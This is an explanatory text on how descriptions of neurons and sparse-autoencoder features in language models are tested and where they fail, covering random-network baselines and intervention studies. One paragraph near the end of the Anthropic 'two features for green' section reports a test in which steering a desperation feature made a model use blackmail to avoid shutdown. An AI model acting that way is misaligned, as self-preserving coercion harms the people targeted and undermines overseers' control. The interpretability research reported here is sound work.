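Garg could interpret the truth probes only after testing them on a second kind of text, and neurons should be tested the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that neurons with an obvious meaning in one collection of text often had a different but equally obvious meaning in another.

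### Neuron 221

BERT is a transformer trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. Researchers often represent a whole sentence by the final activation of a special token that BERT places at its start. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed this activation, which has 768 neurons, for 624,712 sentences from four collections. They picked neurons at random and read the sentences on which each neuron's value was highest.

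Among questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In online novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who had seen the top sentences from only one of these sources could have confidently given the neuron a label that didn't fit the other two.

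To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They did not know whether a set came from the top of a ranking or had been drawn at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
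| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. The most informative baseline is the random directions, which Bolukbasi and colleagues chose without looking at what BERT does. The top sentences for these directions shared a pattern as often as the top sentences for neurons did. A clear pattern among a direction's top-activating examples is therefore poor evidence that the network uses that direction for anything.

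Bolukbasi and colleagues propose a mostly geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences on one subject form a cluster. The ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to come from the same cluster, and a reader sees what they have in common. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple linear classifier could usually identify which collection a sentence came from, so the cluster furthest along a given direction differs between collections. Annotators probably added some patterns of their own, since one reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another 0.56.

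Unusual sentences made the problem worse. The 1% of Quora questions that were most unlike the rest made up 48% of all top-activating examples, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was a top example for 56 neurons. But removing the most unusual 10% of questions did not eliminate the illusion.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each of four collections into fifths by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs in one collection. Between 23% and 30% of pairs showed one, depending on the collection, but only 1.9% did in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so the neurons carry some general information, much of it about common words such as "can" and "is". Most of the trends,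 however, hold only within one collection.

These results concern one activation per sentence in one model. Later researchers have tried to avoid the problem by using more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, a large mixture of text sources, to describe neurons that promote a particular next token. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two of those sources, which makes a consistent pattern more meaningful. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron were most active in only one kind of text.

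Even a mixed corpus can leave out the relevant passages. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia, a public website of features, listed 45 activating examples for it, most of them about the English word "the". When Liu and colleagues gave the model nearly every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, 22 tokens activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. These tokens included pieces of Italian words such as "nella" ("in the"), and the description "Italian prepositional articles" then held for every test sentence.

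### GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2

Bolukbasi and colleagues needed people to read the sentences, but in 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 instead and published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. The vast majority scored poorly on OpenAI's simulation test. About 1,700, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered that a description accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

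OpenAI presented this as a first attempt. It reported that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and its researchers noticed that GPT-4's descriptions were often too broad. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description, and when the describing model was more capable. Describing models have improved greatly since then, so the low scores are weak evidence of what a current model could write. A more lasting problem is that even the high scores were misleading.

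*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 best descriptions and found that they often didn't match the neurons' activity. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put them into sentences. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of them. The researchers also collected words and phrases that did activate the neuron, and only 50% of those fitted the description. For example, a neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and one described as responding to reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

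A description can be this inaccurate and still score well because OpenAI calculated each score from only ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activity and five drawn at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the years 2000 and 2001". The error lowers the score only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description would get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time despite being wrong about one of the two years.

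### Swapping the values of neurons

The audit also used patching to test whether the described neurons affect the model's output. If a neuron carries the year, copying its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from "2024" to "2001".

Huang and colleagues made swaps of this kind in tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well GPT-4's descriptions linked them to the relevant concept, such as numbers or places, and swapped the values of the top-ranked ones. On most tasks, these swaps changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They did better than random swaps only for numbers.

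They also ranked neurons by measured activity, choosing those that were active on the relevant words and inactive on others. These neurons had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the top 20% accounted for about 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. Activity can therefore help find neurons that matter, but GPT-4's descriptions lost much of the information in the activity they summarised. Their wording was often too vague to recover it. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear, for example, whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

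Even the activity ranking worked only for hundreds of neurons together. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron reliably changed the answer. Individual neurons may therefore be the wrong unit to describe, and if so, better descriptions of them would not help much.

### Different ways for a description to fail

A single score cannot show why a description is bad. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replace it with four:

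- *Clarity* is high if passages written to fit the description activate the feature more than ordinary passages do.
- *Responsiveness* is high if, among ordinary passages, those that express the concept activate the feature more than those that do not.
- *Purity* is high if strong activity is exclusive to the concept.
- *Faithfulness* is high if changing the feature's strength makes the model write more about the concept.

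Clarity and responsiveness both equal |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that a passage with the concept activates the feature more than a passage without it. A feature whose activations don't differ between the two kinds of passage has p = 0.5 and scores 0. Faithfulness compares the share of the model's continuations that express the concept when the feature is off with the highest share that steering the feature can produce. If the share rises from 10% to 55%, the feature scores 0.5, because 45 points is half of the possible 90-point increase.

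One of their features is active on the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". A model asked to write about belts will produce sentences about clothing, which do not activate the feature, so clarity is low. Responsiveness and purity are high because the ordinary passages that most strongly activate the feature contain the word "belt", so a researcher who measured only those two would miss the problem.

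Puri and colleagues also checked another group's descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which were written by a model tuned to do well on simulation. The 10% with the best simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the average, and their purity was worse. A researcher with thousands of features might keep only the highest-scoring descriptions, which here would have favoured neurons that also respond to things the descriptions leave out.

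### Descriptions from the output side

Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured the two sides of a feature separately. For the feature that is active on text about business competition and promotes words of war, a description written from the input side would say "competition" and one written from the output side would say "war". They compared three ways of producing descriptions, each of which gives a describing model different evidence:

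- *MaxAct* uses the passages that activate the feature most.
- *VocabProj* uses the feature's direction. It multiplies this direction by each token's unembedding vector and lists the 50 tokens with the highest results and the 50 with the lowest.
- *TokenChange* runs the model on 32 random prompts, holds the feature at a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores change most on average.

In the input test, another model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average than the other five. In the output test, a judge sees three sets of texts and has to pick the one produced by steering the described feature. The other two sets are produced by steering random features. Each set has twelve short texts, written from three openings such as "I think" at each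 of four steering strengths.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed the input test, followed by the percentage that passed the output test. "Residual" features come from the running activation that every layer adds to, and "MLP" features come from one component within a layer. For the last column, the describing model received the evidence from all three methods.

| Model and features | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | All three |
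|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, residual SAE | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAE | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons | 85.6 / 36.9 | 71.2 / 45.8 | 74.0 / 43.8 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
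| GPT-2 small, residual SAE | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP SAE | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 |

The gap between input and output results is clearest for the neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct. Their MaxAct descriptions passed the input test 85.6% of the time but the output test only 36.9% of the time, when guessing would pass 33.3%. A reader of these descriptions would know a good deal about when the neurons are active but almost nothing about what they do. The low output score may be partly due to the test, because a single neuron can have too little effect on the text for a judge to notice. Descriptions from the output side also passed the output test less than half the time.

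Output-side methods outperform MaxAct on the output test less generally than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest. They clearly did better for Gemma and for Llama's neurons, but MaxAct descriptions did about as well or better for the residual features of Llama and GPT-2. Combining evidence helped more consistently on the input test, where using all three kinds beat each single method in every row of the results table. For Gemma's residual features, combining all three also raised the output score by 8.4 points over the best single method.

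Gur-Arieh and colleagues then read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features, considering only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions matched for 41% of the features. For 23%, the output description was a more general version of the input one, as when a feature active on bird species promoted birdwatching vocabulary. For another 23%, the descriptions covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear connection.

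Output-side descriptions can also help find activating inputs that a corpus misses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of Gemma's "dead" features, for which Neuronpedia had recorded no activity, and wrote prompts based on the features' output-side descriptions. The prompts activated 62% of the residual features and 9% of the MLP features. In most cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough.

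### Why VocabProj does not measure an effect

Although VocabProj and TokenChange both produce lists of promoted tokens, only TokenChange intervenes on the model. Let h be the activation at some layer, v the feature's direction, and m the amount by which a researcher raises the feature. Let g(h) be everything that the later layers add to the activation, and let U be the table of unembedding vectors. Leaving aside a final rescaling step, the token scores then change by

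U(mv) + U[g(h + mv) − g(h)]

The first term is the feature's direct contribution, and the second is its effect through later layers. VocabProj calculates only U(v), from the weights alone. Suppose the direct term raises the score of "war" by 2, but this causes a later layer to lower it by 3. VocabProj would list "war" as a promoted token, although raising the feature makes the word less likely. TokenChange measures the total change, including the effect through later layers.

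Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore call VocabProj "correlative". It shows that a feature's direction lines up with the vectors of certain tokens, and a feature that lines up with tokens this way often promotes them. The closer a feature is to the output, the less the second term can matter. Liu and colleagues report that in early layers the tokens from VocabProj often resemble the ones that activate the feature. A description based on those tokens may look like independent evidence about the feature's effect on the output while only repeating what activates it.

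TokenChange has the usual weakness of steering, since it turns the feature on in random prompts where it would normally be inactive.

### An agent that tests both sides

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues released DAFI, a language model agent that intervenes on a feature in the contexts that activate it. The agent describes what activates the feature and what the feature promotes, tests both descriptions, and uses the results to decide what to revise or test next, for up to ten rounds. It also writes a third description of how the two are connected. For example, if a feature is active on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely", the third description might be that mentions of cats lead to affectionate language.

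DAFI's input test includes near misses, sentences close to the description that should not activate the feature. Its output test raises a description's score for covering tokens that the feature promotes and lowers it for covering tokens that the feature suppresses. Suppose that raising the cat feature increases the score of "cute" by 2, "lovely" by 1 and "and" by 1, and reduces the score of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" covers "cute" and "lovely", which account for 3 of the 4 points of increase, so it scores 0.75. "Words for an animal's character" also covers "fierce", so it loses 0.25 and scores 0.5.

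On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% on the input side, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent. On the output side, it scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for TokenChange. The output comparison favours DAFI because DAFI could revise its descriptions in response to their scores and was tested on the same token changes it had used to write them, while TokenChange made a single attempt. The result shows that DAFI summarises the observed effects well, but we would need new prompts to test how well its descriptions predict unseen effects.

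Liu and colleagues then compared the input and output sides of 215 features whose descriptions had passed for both. The two sides expressed the same concept in 29.3% of these features. In another 63.7%, the concepts differed but had an identifiable connection. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes places such as Malibu, Kauai and Puglia. The remaining 7% had no clear connection between the two sides, such as a feature that is active on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry".

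An input label would often have missed what these features do, but the difference between the two sides does not show that a feature reflects more than the statistics of text. Writing about tourism often mentions Malibu, so word counts could have predicted that pair. The intervention adds evidence that the model uses this feature to make the destinations more likely. Neither the intervention nor the third description shows the steps between the feature and the destinations. The third description names a sensible relation between the two ends, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it.

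The exact percentages are uncertain because sorting features into categories takes judgement. A language model helped assign the categories, and when two of the researchers independently labelled 40 features, they agreed on 70% of them. The tests also covered only two small models, the larger with about two billion parameters.

### Two features for green

Two features can still be indistinguishable when described by both the text that activates them and the tokens they promote. A note in Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates* describes two features that were active when a model was asked for the colour of grass. They came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces what a model's layers compute instead of copying a single activation. Both features activated most strongly on examples about green in computer code, and nearly all the tokens they directly promoted were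 versions of "green". But suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

The researchers found that the two features influence different later features. The feature with no effect was connected to features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours on a web page. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". So the researchers also asked the model for the hex value of green. When they suppressed the hex feature, the answer changed from 00FF00, which is green, to 0000FF, which is blue.

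Anthropic ranks these connections by combining the weights between two features with statistics on how often both are active. It tested their value on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group using different kinds of information. In the table, 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5.

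| Information about each feature | Average position of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and directly promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, a score of 0.457 means the right feature had an average rank of 2.8, compared with 2.4 for the best score and 3 for guessing. The downstream connections helped, but not enough to replace the intervention. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting, and ten groups is a small sample. Anthropic also chose groups in which the usual evidence looked alike, so we can't infer from the near-failure of top-activating examples here how well they work for features that look different.

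The note ends with a case where the choice of feature matters for safety. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could use blackmail to prevent it. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features whose examples and promoted tokens concerned desperation. Raising one of them made the model resort to blackmail, while raising the others had no effect. That one feature was connected to features about acting on desperation, and the others were connected to features about discussing it.

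### What input-side descriptions do well

Descriptions written from activating passages are still useful for knowing when a feature is active, for instance when someone is searching for the parts of a model that respond to medical text. MaxAct was the best single method for this purpose in every row of the table from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The high error rates that Huang and colleagues found came from one early describing model, and DAFI's results show that a description can be much more accurate if someone tests it on near misses and revises it.

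Activating passages are also a good place to start. DAFI's first input descriptions scored 82.1% when it began with Neuronpedia's examples and 72.7% when it began by testing single tokens. The descriptions that began with examples also scored slightly higher after revision. Huang and colleagues, whose audit was the harshest, still accept that GPT-4's descriptions can be useful "in exploring hypotheses about model computations". Anthropic's researchers had to notice that two features were about green before they could ask which one produced the answer.

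Whether this is the most efficient way to get a hypothesis depends on how many features a researcher wants to describe. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that MaxAct takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj to describe all of Gemma 2 2B's MLP features, even with a small corpus. But one pass through a corpus covers every feature. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, testing single tokens required 87% less text than a corpus pass to describe one feature, but 86% more to describe a hundred.

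## Well-described features in networks that were never trained

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the top sentences for random directions in BERT shared patterns as often as the top sentences for its neurons. But BERT was a trained network that gave similar sentences similar activations, so its training could still explain the patterns. Researchers can rule this out by describing the features of a network with random weights.

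### Why compare with an untrained network

An untrained network's features can only reflect the text, the network's architecture, or the SAE, which researchers still have to train. If researchers compare a trained network with an untrained one and keep these three the same, along with the describing model and the scoring method, the networks differ only in their weights, so only a difference in scores could be credited to training.

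An untrained network could have a feature that is easy to describe, such as one for Hebrew script. In the model that Bricken and colleagues studied, most Hebrew letters begin with the same token. Every transformer, trained or not, has a fixed vector for each token, so an SAE could find a direction that is active on this one. The passages that activate it would be full of Hebrew, so a describing model would output "Hebrew script". This description would predict the feature's activity well, even though the untrained network would only be giving different tokens different vectors.

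### Five versions of Pythia

Heap, Lawson and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (first released in January 2025, published at ICLR 2026). They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and tested five versions of each.

| Version | Weights inside the network | Vectors for the input tokens |
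|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Step 0 | Pythia's values before training | Pythia's values before training |
| Re-randomised, with embeddings | Random | Random |
| Re-randomised, without embeddings | Random | Learned |
| Noise control | Learned | New random vector each time a token occurs |

The re-randomised versions replace the trained weights with random ones that have the same mean and variance. For each version, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on several layers, using 100 million tokens of web text. They drew 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions mainly by fuzzing. The score is the chance that the judging model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

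In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5.

The noise control shows that the procedure does not give every feature a high score. The control's input carries no information about which tokens are in the text, so no description of the text can predict its features. But in the random networks, each token has the same vector wherever it occurs, which seems to be enough for a good score even if the vector is random.

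Training the SAEs on ten times as much data gave similar results. Heap and colleagues also tried very small SAEs on the trained Pythia-1B, with only four features active at a time. These SAEs reconstructed the activations much less accurately than the main ones, but descriptions of their features scored about as well.

### "Trainers", "Christian" and "Stark"

In the paper's sample of features from Pythia-6.9B, nearly all of those from the random networks are active on a single token in their top passages, although their descriptions often suggest something more abstract. A feature from layer 12 of the step-0 network is active on "trainers" in passages about tennis clubs, simulation equipment and sports shoes. Its description begins with people who train others, which fits only the tennis passage.

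Another feature is active on "Christian", and its description mentions religion, but two of its three top passages are about Hans Christian Andersen. A third is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company, and its description refers to having authority over something. In both cases the passages share a string of letters rather than a meaning, which a reader could not tell from the descriptions alone.

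Single-token features are also the easiest to score, as a researcher pointed out in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion of the paper. A judging model only has to look for the token. The same researcher said that an untrained network would not have, for example, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text. That may depend on the architecture, since some transformers add a fixed vector for each position, which an SAE could find just as it could find a fixed vector for a token.

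### Measuring how many tokens activate a feature

To capture this difference, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. They took its top-activating examples, added up its strength on each distinct token t, and divided by the total to get that token's share pₜ. They then computed the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σₜ pₜ ln pₜ

In the invented example about "court" and the subject of law, all the activity of the word feature falls on "court", so its entropy is 0. If the activity of the subject feature is split equally between "court", "judge", "tribunal" and "appeal", its entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If 70% of it falls on "court" and 10% on each of the other three words, the entropy is 0.94.

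Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks, but it tended to be lower in the random networks and did not rise in the same way. Entropy therefore distinguishes trained from random networks in the later layers, where the fuzzing scores may not.

A feature can have high entropy without being abstract. The noise control's features had high entropy in every layer because they were active on unrelated tokens. Also, "court", "Court" and "courts" count as three tokens, so a feature split equally between them would have an entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.10, although it tracks only one word.

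Entropy is more informative when considered together with the same feature's description score. In the random networks, features with higher entropy, meaning they were active on more kinds of token, generally had lower scores. The trained network had some features with both high entropy and a high score. These features are the best candidates for something that training produced, but an average over 100 features can hide them.

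### What a random matrix preserves

Heap and colleagues used a toy model to show how sparse structure in the input can survive random weights. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions from a long list, as an SAE assumes:

x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Most of the strengths z are zero for any one token. Multiplying x by a matrix W gives

Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃) + …

Multiplying by W changes the features' directions but not their strengths. If d₁ represented the token "tasks" before the multiplication, Wd₁ represents it afterwards, and the same passages activate it. An SAE trained on the new activations could therefore find features with the same descriptions, whatever the values in W.

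This argument doesn't cover the non-linear steps in transformers. Heap and colleagues therefore passed artificial data through a small random network with a non-linear step. The data's sparse structure was still visible in the output, and the network even seemed to increase it. SAEs could describe the outputs almost as sparsely when the inputs had no sparse structure. Some of the sparseness may therefore come from the architecture rather than the text, but Heap and colleagues don't determine how much each contributes in Pythia.

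### The one-layer model

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic randomised their one-layer model by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix, then trained an SAE on it. Many of the SAE's features were active on single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of these features that made much sense.

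Heap and colleagues cite the work of Bricken and colleagues as a case in which automated scores distinguished the trained network from the random one, but the trained network scored higher only when single-token features were excluded. With those features included, the median score for predicting a feature's activity was higher for the random network, because it had more of them and they were active on their token even at low strengths. Without them, the random network's features did about as well as ordinary neurons.

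An invented example shows how such a mixture can make two very different networks look the same.

| Network | Single-token features | Other features | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 40%, scoring 0.95 | 60%, scoring 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random | 70%, scoring 0.95 | 30%, scoring 0.55 | 0.83 |

The averages are equal, although most features in the trained network respond to something beyond a single token and have fairly good descriptions. Reporting single-token features separately from the others would show the difference.

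Two other tests favoured the trained network. A human rater gave its features higher scores, partly because the rating included the tokens each feature promotes. In an automated version of that test, Claude read a feature's description and judged whether particular tokens were likely to come next. Its median accuracy was 0.74 for the trained network and 0.5, or chance level, for the random one. Random output weights have no relation to the text, so a sensible effect on the output, unlike a sensible pattern of activity, cannot come from the text alone.

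### Chess and Othello

The board-game results are much clearer. For *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the sixth layer of an Othello model and a chess model. The Othello model is the one Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on random games. The chess model has the same architecture and was trained on 16 million human games. As a baseline, they used the same models with random weights.

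They checked features against a list of facts about the board, such as which piece is on f3, rather than writing descriptions. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each fact and averaged the results. For reconstruction, they chose features that were right at least 95% of the time about some fact, then used them together to rebuild the boards of 1,000 new games.

| Measure | SAE on random network | SAE on trained network | Linear probe |
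|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These numbers are F1 scores, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is how often the fact is true when the detector reports it, and recall R is how often the detector reports the fact when it is true. A perfect detector scores 1. The trained networks' SAEs scored far higher than the random networks' SAEs, but they missed information that a probe could recover.

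Heap and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences between text and board games. An idea such as "serendipitous" is rare in text and has its own word, so sparse structure in the input already corresponds to meaning. A useful idea in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily rare and has no token of its own.

The scoring probably matters too. A describing model fits its description to the passages, so it can find a suitable one for any feature that is active on one token. Karvonen and colleagues instead chose their facts in advance, and a single move reveals few of them. Suppose an Othello feature is active only just after a disc lands on a certain square. The disc is always there when the feature is active, so the feature's precision is 1. If the disc is there in 20 of the sampled positions and the feature is active in only one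 of them, its recall is 0.05 and its F1 score is about 0.10. A description of the same feature as "a move to this square" could get a perfect score.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing and scoring descriptions for the random chess network. If the descriptions scored well, the scoring method would explain much of the contrast.

### Autoencoders that are partly random

The SAE may also contribute to good scores. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model trained and randomized part of the SAE instead. Their experiment tests whether the usual scores show that an SAE has found the right features in a trained model, not whether features reflect the model or the text.

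The researchers built three baselines by restricting either the decoder, which contains the features' directions, or the encoder, which determines when they are active:

- *Frozen decoder*: The directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns normally.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: The directions start out random and can move only a limited amount, while the encoder learns normally.
- *Frozen encoder*: The encoder's weights are random, and the SAE learns only the activity thresholds and the decoder.

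They tested descriptions by detection, using 200 features from each SAE. The best baseline scored 0.87, and a fully trained SAE scored 0.90. The table shows the other results for one common SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
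| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE reproduces. In the probing test, researchers pick the one feature that best separates texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and measure how accurately it classifies new texts. In the editing test, they replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeds if the model's output then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

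Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the two baseline scores come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did best on probing but much worse on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across three layers of two models, the researchers compared a fully trained SAE with a baseline 30 times on each measure. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 comparisons for probing and 20 for editing, even though each SAE had only three training runs.

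The small gaps are still a problem for anyone who treats these scores as proof. Among 73,728 features, some will match a property such as sentiment by chance, which helps explain why random directions do well on probing. The tests are also imprecise. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, and found two measures unfit for use and noise problems in the others.

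### How random the baselines are

The detection result is weaker evidence than it seems. A description covers when a feature is active, and two of the three baselines can learn this because their encoders train in the usual way on the activations of a trained language model. The frozen encoder is the only one that makes a feature's activity depend on a random direction, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

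The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more about directions than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it can turn by up to about 37°. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that a given target lies within that range of at least one starting point is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction can turn towards a target without reaching it. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction r is almost at right angles to any given target f, so the direction 0.8r + 0.6f is allowed. Its cosine with f is about 0.6, whereas the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02.

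The frozen decoder's directions can't change during training, so its probing score of 0.69 is stronger evidence that a high score doesn't require learned directions. But the directions in the version that scored 0.69 weren't entirely arbitrary, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations.

### Features that a good reconstruction misses

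Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct number to use at once. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

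An SAE can rebuild so much from so few features because some features are far more common than others. In this experiment, the most common features were active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about 0.0003%. Under this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature occurrences, so an SAE that finds only those features captures most of what it has to rebuild.

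The experiment with artificial features shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features, but its recovery rates may not apply to real models. The most common 9% of the artificial features were each active in at least 2.6% of the samples. But Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in Anthropic's one-layer model study, and the SAE still found a feature for it. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike features in text. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its partly random versions again did nearly as well as the fully trained one.

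### What the scores leave undecided

Neither paper shows that trained networks lack learned features. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this, and their entropy results suggest the opposite. Korznikov and colleagues call their work a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs". A high average score can't show whether a network's features reflect learned computation or only identify tokens, because it is compatible with both.

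Recurrence of features across SAEs is evidence of learning only if it is higher in a trained network than in an untrained one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of many sizes on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger SAE, and between 26% and 59% of features matched across SAEs trained on different collections of text. This counts against the idea that features are accidents of a particular SAE. But features that identify common tokens in an untrained network might recur in the same way, because those tokens are common in most collections.

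For a single feature, the comparison can be more specific. A researcher who finds a "legal subjects" feature in a late layer could search the same layer of an untrained copy for the feature with the most similar activity. If that feature is active only on "court", the researcher could compare the two on passages that use other legal words to see what the trained feature adds. If it fits the description equally well, the description gives no reason to credit training with the feature, though an intervention could still show that the trained network uses it.

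## Copying a new sequence and answering in two steps

Even an untrained network can have features that are easy to describe, because the text it processes is regular. Tasks where those regularities don't help give better evidence of learned computation. If a passage contains "A B" and later "A", a trained language model will usually predict "B", even when A and B are random tokens that never occurred together in its training text. Co-occurrence statistics are more useful for naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, since "Dallas", "capital" and "Austin" probably occur near one another, but a model that relied on them would skip the step of identifying the state. Researchers have traced both the copying and the two-step computation inside trained models.

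### How a model copies random tokens

Hardly any text contains "lamp seven", so a table of word counts gives no basis for predicting "seven" after "lamp seven frog lamp". A model can predict it only by using the earlier part of the sequence.

Transformers move information between tokens with attention heads. At each token, a head assigns a weight to that token and to every earlier one, and the weights add up to 1. It then adds a weighted sum to the current token's activation:

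z = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ

Here pᵢ is the weight of token i, and vᵢ is a vector that the head computes from token i's activation. A head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. The weights come from a learned formula that scores how well the current token's activation matches each of the others.

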